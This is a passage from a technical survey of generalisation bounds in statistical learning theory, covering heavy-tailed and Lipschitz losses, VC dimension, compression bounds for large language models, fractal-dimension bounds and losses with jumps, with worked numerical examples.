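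To obtain the lower bound in general, Mendelson assumes a small-ball condition. For some κ and ε above zero, every two functions f and h in the class must satisfy

P(|f(x) − h(x)| ≥ κ‖f − h‖) ≥ ε.

For a single pair of functions, f and h then differ by at least κ‖f − h‖ on at least a fraction ε/2 of the training inputs, except with a probability that falls exponentially in εn. Their average squared difference is therefore at least (εκ²/2)‖f − h‖². The constant εκ²/2 can replace the ½ in the argument above if the ¼ is also changed to match. For linear functions of Gaussian inputs, κ = 1/2 allows ε = 0.62. For linear functions of a single input that follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose fourth moment is infinite, κ = 1/2 still allows ε = 0.45.

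Covering the whole class at once only requires the complexity of the functions within r of f* to be at most a constant times r. For small r, this is weaker than the classical theorem's requirement, which uses r². The noise affects only the second condition, so the error can fall as the noise falls.

Mendelson's example is regression with random ±1 inputs and weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. With 1,000 weights, 10,000 examples and noise of ±0.01, the classical theorem bounds the squared distance from the true weights by about 0.017, ignoring constants, and this bound doesn't change with the noise level. The correct rate gives about 0.00001. The gap is this large even though all the data are bounded.

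The small-ball condition fails if some functions differ only on very rare inputs. *Learning bounded subsets of Lₚ* (2020) points out that this can happen even in bounded classes, where heavy tails are not a problem.

### The witness condition

*Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (2016), by Grünwald and Mehta, gives an example of such a class that is still easy to learn. The input is a positive integer j with probability proportional to 1/j², and the target is pure Gaussian noise with variance 1. The class contains the zero function and, for each j, a function that equals 1 at j and 0 elsewhere. The j-th function differs from the zero function with probability about 0.61/j², which approaches zero as j grows, so the small-ball condition fails.

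Grünwald and Mehta instead use conditions on the excess loss X, the loss of f minus the loss of f* on a random example. The central condition requires E exp(−ηX) ≤ 1 for some η > 0 and every f, so that f rarely beats f* by much. It holds with η = 1/2 in this example. The witness condition requires constants u and c above zero with

E[X · 1(X ≤ u)] ≥ c · E X

for every f, where 1(X ≤ u) is 1 if X ≤ u and 0 otherwise. In other words, a fixed share of the expected excess loss must remain when one ignores excess losses above u.

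Without the witness condition, a poor predictor can look as good as f* on most training sets. Suppose its excess loss is 1,000,000 on one example in 10,000 and 0 on the others, as in the earlier example of a rare large loss. The central condition holds because X is never negative. The witness condition excludes this predictor unless u is at least 1,000,000. In the integer example, u = 5 works with c = 0.87 for every j, because the excess loss is usually moderate on the rare occasions when the functions differ from f*.

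### Losses with few finite moments

The weakest tail conditions require only that some moment of the loss be finite. Aminian's *Generalization Bounds under Heavy-Tailed Losses* assumes a bound on the (1 + ε)-th moment for some ε between 0 and 1. The uniform, information-theoretic and PAC-Bayes bounds on the generalisation gap are then of order n^(−ε/(1+ε)). The table omits constants and complexity terms.

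| Highest finite moment | Rate | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | n^(−1/11) | 0.43 |
| 1.25 | n^(−1/5) | 0.16 |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 0.046 |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 0.01 |

No proof can improve these rates in general. Suppose the loss is n^(1/(1+ε)) with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise, so that its (1 + ε)-th moment is 1. About 37% of training sets of size n miss the large value and have a training loss of zero. For these sets, the generalisation gap equals the population loss, n^(−ε/(1+ε)), which is the rate in the theorem. With ε = 1/2 and n = 10,000, the large value is about 464 and occurs on average once in 10,000 examples.

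*Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued Lₚ Correlation V_α* (2026) obtains the same exponent with a different measure of the dependence between W and S. It also notes that a finite first moment alone does not guarantee a polynomial rate. The example above shows why, since at ε = 0 the loss is n with probability 1/n and the gap is 1 on 37% of training sets for every n.

In *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024) derive PAC-Bayes bounds whose rate improves from 1/√n when the loss has two finite moments to 1/n as the number of moments grows and the loss becomes essentially bounded. They truncate the loss at a threshold t. When the training loss is near zero, a theorem for losses bounded by t gives an error of order t/n for the part below t. The part above t contributes at most the p-th moment divided by t^(p−1). Setting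 t = n^(1/p) makes both terms of order n^(−(p−1)/p).

A sample can't confirm any of these tail conditions, because it may contain none of the rare examples with very large losses. A limit on the moments therefore has to come from knowledge of how the data are generated. *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails* (2019), for example, gives a bound for losses with three finite moments, but computing it requires a valid upper limit on the second moment. By contrast, one can often calculate the Lipschitz constant of a loss from its formula.

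### Lipschitz losses in place of bounded ones

Other results therefore do the opposite and assume that the loss is Lipschitz instead of bounded. This works well when the targets contain outliers. If a faulty sensor records a target of 1,000,000, changing the prediction from 0 to 1 changes the absolute loss by 1 but the squared loss by about two million. *Statistical learning with Lipschitz and convex loss functions* (2018) makes the general point that, with a Lipschitz loss, the targets do not appear in the complexity term.

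Lederer (2020), in *Risk Bounds for Robust Deep Learning*, used this to bound the population loss of neural networks when the inputs and the noise have only finite second moments. The theorem covers the absolute and Huber losses. With probability at least 1 − t,

F(w) ≤ F_S(w) + 16L · Rad + 236L(m + s)/(t√n),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the prediction. The number s is the root mean square noise around a reference network, and m is the root mean square of the largest difference between any network in the class and that reference. The failure probability t now divides the last term, whereas it appears only inside a logarithm for bounded losses. With L = m = s = 1, 10,000 examples and t = 0.05, the term is 94, compared with 0.012 for a loss between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about nine billion examples.

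High-probability stability bounds usually assume a bounded loss as well. For a γ-uniformly stable algorithm and a loss between 0 and M, *Algorithmic Stability I* bounds the typical size of the generalisation gap by a multiple of γ + M/√n. In 2014 Kontorovich proposed replacing the bounded range with the sub-Gaussian diameter of the data. This diameter, Δ, is the smallest σ for which the distance between two independent examples, multiplied by a random sign, is σ-sub-Gaussian. Standard Gaussian data on the real line have an infinite ordinary diameter, but Δ = √2.

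Suppose that replacing x with x′ in the training set changes some quantity g by at most a times the distance between them. Then

P(|g − E g| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2a²nΔ²)).

The proof reveals the examples one at a time and, at each step, compares g with its value when an independent copy replaces the new example. The difference is symmetric and never larger than a times the distance between the example and its copy, so the signed distance controls its exponential moments. For the average of 10,000 standard Gaussians, a = 1/n, and the chance of a deviation of 0.05 or more is at most 0.4%. Applying this to a learning algorithm requires showing that its loss changes at most in proportion to the distance an example moves. The method therefore replaces boundedness with a tail condition on the data and a Lipschitz condition on the algorithm.

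Two papers from 2026 still assume bounded data. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) considers predictors h whose outputs have length at most a_h on every input. If the loss is L-Lipschitz in the output and its value at output zero is the same for every label, all losses of h lie within La_h of that value. The loss of each predictor h is therefore La_h-sub-Gaussian, so the tail condition follows from the Lipschitz assumption and the bound on the outputs.

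The PAC-Bayes bound then contains the average of exp(λ²L²a_h²/(2n)) over the reference distribution. For a linear model with 100 standard Gaussian weights, inputs of length at most 1, L = 1, 10,000 examples and λ = 50, this term adds 0.29 to the bound. At λ = 100 the average is infinite, because the reference distribution includes arbitrarily large weights. Lemire Paquin and colleagues also assume that the loss is smooth, so that they can turn the guarantee for a random predictor into one for the predictor with the average weights.

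Nguwi and Privault (2026), in *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function*, bound the generalisation gap using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. If a function has Lipschitz constant 1, its averages under two distributions differ by at most the Wasserstein distance between them. For any network, the gap is therefore at most the Lipschitz constant of its loss, as a function of the example, times the Wasserstein distance between the population and the sample.

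That distance shrinks slowly, like n^(−1/d), where d is the total number of inputs and outputs. For ten inputs, one output and 10,000 examples, n^(−1/d) is 0.43, before multiplying by the slope and a constant. The rate is slow because, as in the covering argument, the bound holds for all Lipschitz functions at once. Nguwi and Privault also prove a rate of 1/√n, but only for examples that are independent of the training data, so that result describes the accuracy of a test set, not the generalisation gap.

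They emphasise that their constants can be computed before training. But when both layers are trained with a fixed step size of 0.01 and a weight penalty of 0.1, the constant contains a factor of about 60 million after 1,000 steps.

The Wasserstein distance is more useful for comparing distributions of the learned parameters. The KL divergence is infinite if the reference distribution gives zero probability to parameters the algorithm might return, however close they are to likely ones. The Wasserstein distance takes this closeness into account, as Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues explain. If the loss is L-Lipschitz in the parameters, the expected generalisation gap is at most L times the average Wasserstein distance between the parameters' distribution given one training example and their overall distribution.

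For the average of 10,000 standard Gaussians under the absolute loss, L = 1 and the Wasserstein bound is about 0.00008, nearly equal to the true gap. The bound of Bu and colleagues is 0.01, and the bound that uses I(S; W) is infinite. Under squared loss, the Wasserstein bound is infinite because the loss has no Lipschitz constant in w, while the bound of Bu and colleagues is 0.014.

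## Can generalisation be bounded with no continuity condition?

A proof needs no continuity condition if it only has to compare training and population loss on a short list of hypotheses. In the parameter-covering argument, the Lipschitz constant is needed only to extend the bound from the listed parameters to all the others. That step is unnecessary if the learned model is itself on the list. Bounds of this kind now cover language models with 70 billion parameters, although they still assume a bounded loss.

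### Finite classes and the VC dimension

Take N hypotheses, fixed before anyone sees the data, and a loss between 0 and 1. As in the parameter covering, applying Hoeffding's inequality to each of them with failure probability δ/N shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis h satisfies

F(h) − F_S(h) ≤ √((log N + log(1/δ))/(2n)).

For a million hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.029, however abruptly the loss changes from one hypothesis to the next.

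A finite class can still be too large to give a useful bound when there are few examples. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) considers choosing a prompt for a language model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000²⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. For a class of this size, the bound is 0.10 with 10,000 examples but vacuous with 100.

For the 0-1 loss, an infinite class may behave like a finite one. One such class contains the classifiers that answer "yes" when a number x exceeds a threshold θ. The loss jumps whenever θ passes an example, but n examples allow only n + 1 patterns of answers. The sign-pattern bound from the discussion of contraction then gives a gap of at most 0.055 for 10,000 examples.

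The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points on which it can produce every pattern of labels. It is 1 for thresholds, because no threshold labels one point "yes" and a larger point "no". A class with VC dimension d produces at most (en/d)^d patterns on n ≥ d points. For linear classifiers with 100 weights and no intercept, d = 100, and the resulting bound on the generalisation gap is 0.35 for 10,000 examples.

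Continuity and the number of parameters do not determine the VC dimension. The classifiers sign(sin(wx)) have a single parameter w, but their VC dimension is infinite. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove in their textbook that a class of binary classifiers is learnable under every distribution exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Large neural networks usually have a finite VC dimension, but it is so large that the resulting generalisation bound is vacuous. A network that can fit random labels on its training set can produce every labelling of that set.

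### Counting bits instead of hypotheses

The hypotheses need not all have the same failure probability δ/N. Fix a code in advance, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, and let K(h) be the number of bits that describe h. Give h the failure probability δ · 2^(−K(h)). For such a code these probabilities add up to at most δ, so every h satisfies

F(h) − F_S(h) ≤ Δ √((K(h) log 2 + log(1/δ))/(2n)),

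where Δ is the length of the interval that contains the loss. With Δ = 1 and 10,000 examples, a model that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a gap of at most 0.19.

The bound depends only on the length of the final description, not on the training procedure. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents that do machine-learning research and test their models on a validation set. Suppose an agent's final model depends on the validation data only through a 100-bit message. Then at most 2¹⁰⁰ models could result, and with 10,000 validation examples the gap is at most 0.06.

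### Language models with billions of parameters

The usual loss for a language model is the cross-entropy of the next token, which has no upper limit. One could bound this loss using the network's weights, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of layers and is closely related to the Lipschitz constant. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues judged this bound far too large to be useful.

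They instead mix the model's prediction with a uniform guess over the V tokens in the vocabulary:

p_smoothed = (1 − α) · p_model + α/V.

The smoothed probability never falls below α/V, so the loss lies in an interval of length log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α) bits. For V = 50,257 and α = 0.1, the interval is 18.8 bits long, and smoothing raises the loss by at most 0.15 bits per token.

To shorten the code, they trained GPT-2 models so that a small number of adjustable values determined all the weights. The bound for the 124-million-parameter version was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 70.76 for an ordinarily trained GPT-2. Uniform guessing has a loss of 15.62 bits, and these papers call a bound vacuous if it is no lower than that. However, compression made the model much worse. Its validation loss was 10.53 bits, against 4.35 for the ordinary model, and its text was often ungrammatical.

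Those bounds treat each document as one example. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts each token as an example instead, which makes n much larger and allows longer codes. Tokens in a text are not independent, so the proof compares the loss on each token with its expected value given the preceding text. The table shows the paper's bounds for models that were trained in the ordinary way and compressed only by storing each weight with fewer bits.

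| Model | Bound, bits per token | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The LLaMA2 models use 2 bits per weight, and the data set has 1.2 trillion tokens. At 70 billion weights the code is about 140 billion bits long, and the square root in the bound is about 0.20, compared with 0.06 at 7 billion. The largest model therefore has the worst bound of the three, even though larger models had a lower training loss.

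The token-level guarantee is narrower than an ordinary generalisation bound because it doesn't cover new contexts. It bounds only the expected loss on next tokens redrawn after the contexts in the training text.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, improved the dependence on code length. Let C be the length of the code per training token, measured in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The earlier bound is proportional to √C, while theirs is

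C log V + Σ√C + √(2C),

plus the loss caused by compression. Σ measures how much the loss varies between tokens. They give the example of a model with 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. The bound on the gap is then about 1.8 nats per token, compared with 11 nats for uniform guessing. They evaluated the bound on the Pythia family of models at 4 bits per parameter, but had to leave out the largest, with 12 billion parameters, because it did not compress properly.

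A fixed number of bits per parameter is a crude measure of what a model has learned. A billion-parameter network trained on only a few examples has learned very little, but rounding its weights still produces a code of billions of bits. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, avoid this by encoding the training process:

- A "student" model generates candidate batches of text from its own distribution, using random numbers that anyone with the same seed can reproduce.
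- A "teacher" model, trained on real data, determines which candidate to accept. The selection rule makes the accepted batch a random sample from the teacher's distribution.
- The student trains on that batch, and the code records only its position in the list of candidates.

Each step adds about as many bits to the code as the KL divergence between teacher and student, so the code is short if the two stay close. Its length doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters. For a model with 247 million parameters, trained on web text one character at a time, the certified gap was 0.26 nats, while uniform guessing has a loss of 4.6 nats. With 4 bits per parameter and the same ratio of data to parameters, the terms C log V and √(2C) alone would add up to 1.16 nats.

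With the data fixed at 2 billion tokens, the bound on the loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the model grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. The bound also improved with scale in experiments on other text with up to a billion parameters. But the code describes the student rather than the teacher. Producing the code can take a search that grows exponentially with the divergence, so Qiu and colleagues calculate its length without writing it out, which is enough because the theorem only requires that the code exists.

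Compression bounds also work for reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer, because the reward is bounded. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) treats the random numbers that select each token as part of the data, so the answer is a fixed function of the prompt, those numbers and the model.

The encoding only has to cover the change to the base model, provided the base model was fixed independently of the training prompts. For a 100-bit change, 10,000 prompts and many sampled answers per prompt, the theorem's penalty is about 0.064. The guaranteed accuracies were within 6–11% of the fine-tuned models' measured accuracy across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

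Description length may also help to compare models. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) bounds the description length of models that fit their training data almost perfectly, using a quantity computed from the training run. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this quantity had a correlation above 0.9 with the generalisation error. None of these results explains why training finds compressible models, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this about their own.

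### Measuring distance by the loss

Another approach uses the geometry of a training run's path to bound the largest generalisation gap at any point on it. Let N(r) be the covering number of a set at radius r. The set's box-counting dimension is the limit of log N(r)/log(1/r) as r approaches 0, or the upper limit if the ratio doesn't converge. It is 1 for a line segment and d for a d-dimensional cube, but it need not be a whole number. For example, the Cantor set, formed by repeatedly removing the middle third of every interval, can be covered by 2^k intervals of length 3^(−k), so its dimension is log 2/log 3, or about 0.63.

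The path that training takes through a space of a million parameters can have a dimension far below a million. Şimşekli and colleagues used this in 2020 to bound the generalisation gap. Bounds in this line of work are of order √((dimension + information)/n), where n is the number of training examples and the information term measures how strongly the path depends on the data. The early proofs covered the path with balls in ordinary parameter distance, so they needed a Lipschitz loss to ensure that nearby parameters have similar losses. The Lipschitz constant multiplies the bound in some versions and appears inside a logarithm in others.

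Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Simsekli (2023), in *Generalization Bounds using Data-Dependent Fractal Dimensions*, removed this conversion by measuring distance with the loss itself:

ρ_S(w, w′) = (1/n) Σᵢ |f(w; zᵢ) − f(w′; zᵢ)|.

ρ_S is a pseudometric, so two different parameter vectors can be at distance zero. For example, the two-layer networks with weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) from the discussion of flat minima are 99 apart in parameter distance, but ρ_S between them is 0.

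If w′ is the centre of the ball that contains w, the gap at w is at most

(gap at w′) + |F_S(w) − F_S(w′)| + |F(w) − F(w′)|.

The second term is at most r by the definition of ρ_S. The third involves new data, which ρ_S doesn't measure. A Lipschitz constant would normally control this term, but Dupuis and colleagues instead divide the path into about √n pieces by population loss and cover each piece separately. If the loss lies between 0 and B, the population loss varies by at most about B/√n within each piece. Nobody can compute these pieces without knowing the data distribution, but the proof only requires that they exist.

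For any ε, γ and η above zero, with probability at least 1 − η − γ, every small enough r then satisfies

largest gap ≤ B/(√n − 1) + B √((2/n) · [(d + ε) log(2/r) + log(√n/η) + I]) + r,

where d is the dimension of the path under ρ_S and I is the information term. With B = 1, d = 2, r = 0.01, η = 0.05 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.08 if I and ε are negligible. This is only an illustration, because the theorem doesn't say how small r has to be.

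### Does the dimension predict the gap?

To test the dimension, Dupuis and colleagues trained networks until they were near a minimum, ran stochastic gradient descent for 5,000 more steps and estimated the dimension of that stretch of the path. They used persistent homology, a method from topology that records the distances at which separate points join into clusters. If m points are spread over a set of dimension d, the sum of these distances typically grows like m^(1 − 1/d), so the dimension can be estimated from the growth rate. In a plane, for instance, 100 times as many points make the sum 10 times as large.

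They varied the learning rate and batch size, with six values of each. The table gives Ψ, the rank correlation Jiang and colleagues used in their experiments to compare networks differing in only one training choice.

| Network and data | Ψ with parameter distance | Ψ with ρ_S |
|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, California house prices | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 7 layers, California house prices | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.81 |
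| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The new distance helped most on the regression task. It takes a lot of computation because it requires the loss of every visited network on every training example, but using a random 40% of the data gave almost the same dimensions.

This test is easier than that of Jiang and colleagues, who also varied depth, width and the optimiser. It also departs from the theorem in two ways. A real run visits finitely many points, and any finite set has dimension zero, so the experiments treat these points as a sample from an underlying continuous path. For classification, the 0-1 loss takes only finitely many values on a sample and would always give dimension zero, so the distance uses cross-entropy, which is unbounded. The experiments estimate d but not I, so they show a correlation rather than a guarantee.

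### The information term

The term I is based on the total mutual information, which is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the dependence between two random objects can raise the probability of any event. Total mutual information is at least as large as the ordinary mutual information in Xu and Raginsky's bounds, and it can be infinite. In the example above, the bound becomes vacuous once I reaches about 4,800 nats, or half a nat per training example. The term I is especially hard to interpret here because the ball centres depend on the data both through the path and through ρ_S.

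Dupuis and colleagues assume that removing one training example hardly changes the covering. This lets them replace I with a simpler term, the information between the data and the whole path, but the bound may then shrink more slowly as the number of examples n grows. In a typical case it falls like n^(−1/3), which is 0.046 for 10,000 examples, compared with 0.01 for n^(−1/2).

*Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets* (Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption and recovers the faster rate. It extends PAC-Bayes bounds from random parameter vectors to random sets, such as whole training paths. The information term becomes the logarithm of how much more likely the observed path is under the training algorithm than under a reference distribution chosen without the data. This term is smaller than the earlier ones, but still generally impossible to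 compute for ordinary training. Persistent homology estimates only the dimension, so it doesn't help compute this term.

Training with added noise is an exception. For Langevin dynamics, a continuous-time version of gradient descent with Gaussian noise, they prove a bound of order

B √((β/n) · ∫ E‖∇F_S(w_t)‖² dt),

where a larger β means less noise. The gradients along the path take the place of a Lipschitz constant. The bound holds at every time up to a fixed limit, so it remains valid if someone uses the training data to decide when to stop. But if β grows in proportion to n, the bound no longer shrinks with more data unless the gradients do.

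### Losses with jumps

Some losses jump as a parameter changes but are well-behaved between the jumps. Suppose a seller chooses a price p between 0 and 1, and a buyer who values the product at v buys it if p ≤ v. The loss is 1 − p after a sale and 1 otherwise. It has slope −1 up to p = v, where it jumps from 1 − v to 1.

In 2018, Balcan, Dick and Vitercik introduced a condition for such problems called dispersion. A collection of piecewise L-Lipschitz losses is (r, k)-dispersed if every ball of radius r in parameter space contains jumps of at most k of the losses. The covering argument then works with one extra term. Moving a parameter to the nearest ball centre changes most losses by at most Lr, and at most k of them by more. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and N balls cover the parameters, the Rademacher complexity is at most

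√(2 log N/n) + Lr + k/n.

Suppose 10,000 buyers have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. With r = 0.001, an interval of length 2r contains 20 values on average, and almost certainly no such interval contains more than 50. The three terms are 0.035, 0.001 and 0.005, so the bound on the gap is about 0.09. If every buyer had the value 0.5, all the jumps would coincide, k/n would be 1 and the bound would be vacuous.

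Dispersion isn't necessary in this example if the buyers are independent, because n values divide the possible prices into only n + 1 intervals and an argument like the one for thresholds works for any distribution. The condition matters more in online learning, where examples arrive one at a time and need not come from a fixed distribution. Without dispersion, an adversary could keep placing jumps inside ever smaller intervals.

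### Rewriting a nearly discontinuous model

In robotics, a model can be so steep that it is almost discontinuous. *Generalization Bounded Implicit Learning of Nearly Discontinuous Functions* (Bianchini, Halm and colleagues, 2021) studies a mass that falls and lands without bouncing. The model must learn the ground's height θ from the mass's position and velocity before and after a short time step Δt. If the mass lands during the step, the predicted velocity is (θ − z)/Δt, where z is its starting height. The Lipschitz constant in θ is therefore 1/Δt, or 200 for a step of 0.005 seconds, and grows without limit as the step gets shorter.

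They rewrite the loss with an extra variable λ, the impulse from the ground:

min over λ of (velocity error given λ)² + (1/ε) · (violation of the contact rules).

Under the rules, the ground can't push the mass from a distance, pull it down or let it sink in. Because the loss allows small violations, a slightly wrong θ no longer has to cause a large velocity error. Enforcing the rules exactly would leave the constant at 200, since λ would then change steeply with θ.

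For a mass of 1 kg, ε = 1/4 and velocity errors of at most 15 m/s, their formulas give a constant of 6,000 for the squared prediction loss and about 240 for the new loss. The main term of their generalisation bound is proportional to this constant divided by √n, so making that term equally small takes about 600 times as many examples with the squared prediction loss. In their own comparison, the difference was more than a factor of 100.

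The guarantee now applies to the new loss. A small value means that each data point lies close to the model's graph, but the prediction at that exact input may still be inaccurate. For example, suppose the true function jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0 and the model jumps at x = 0.001. The prediction at x = 0.0005 is off by 1, but the data point is only 0.0005 from the model's graph if the graph includes the jump as a vertical line. Measuring error this way is reasonable if the measured inputs are noisy as well as the outputs. The method still uses a Lipschitz constant, and it requires enough knowledge of the physics to write down the rules.

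### Why the loss still has to be bounded

The finite-class, VC and compression bounds above all assume a bounded loss or make it bounded by smoothing the predictions, as do the dispersion argument and the bounds for rewritten losses. Certified stability also needs the loss to have a finite range. Dupuis and colleagues need boundedness to keep the number of balls finite, so a sub-Gaussian condition can't replace it in their proof. The 2020 result of Şimşekli and colleagues allowed sub-Gaussian losses but required them to be Lipschitz.

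Without a limit on the size of the loss or on its tails, even a class with one hypothesis can have a large generalisation gap. In the earlier example of a rare loss of 1,000,000, a single hypothesis needs no covering argument and takes no bits to describe, but most training sets of 1,000 examples contain no example with that loss.
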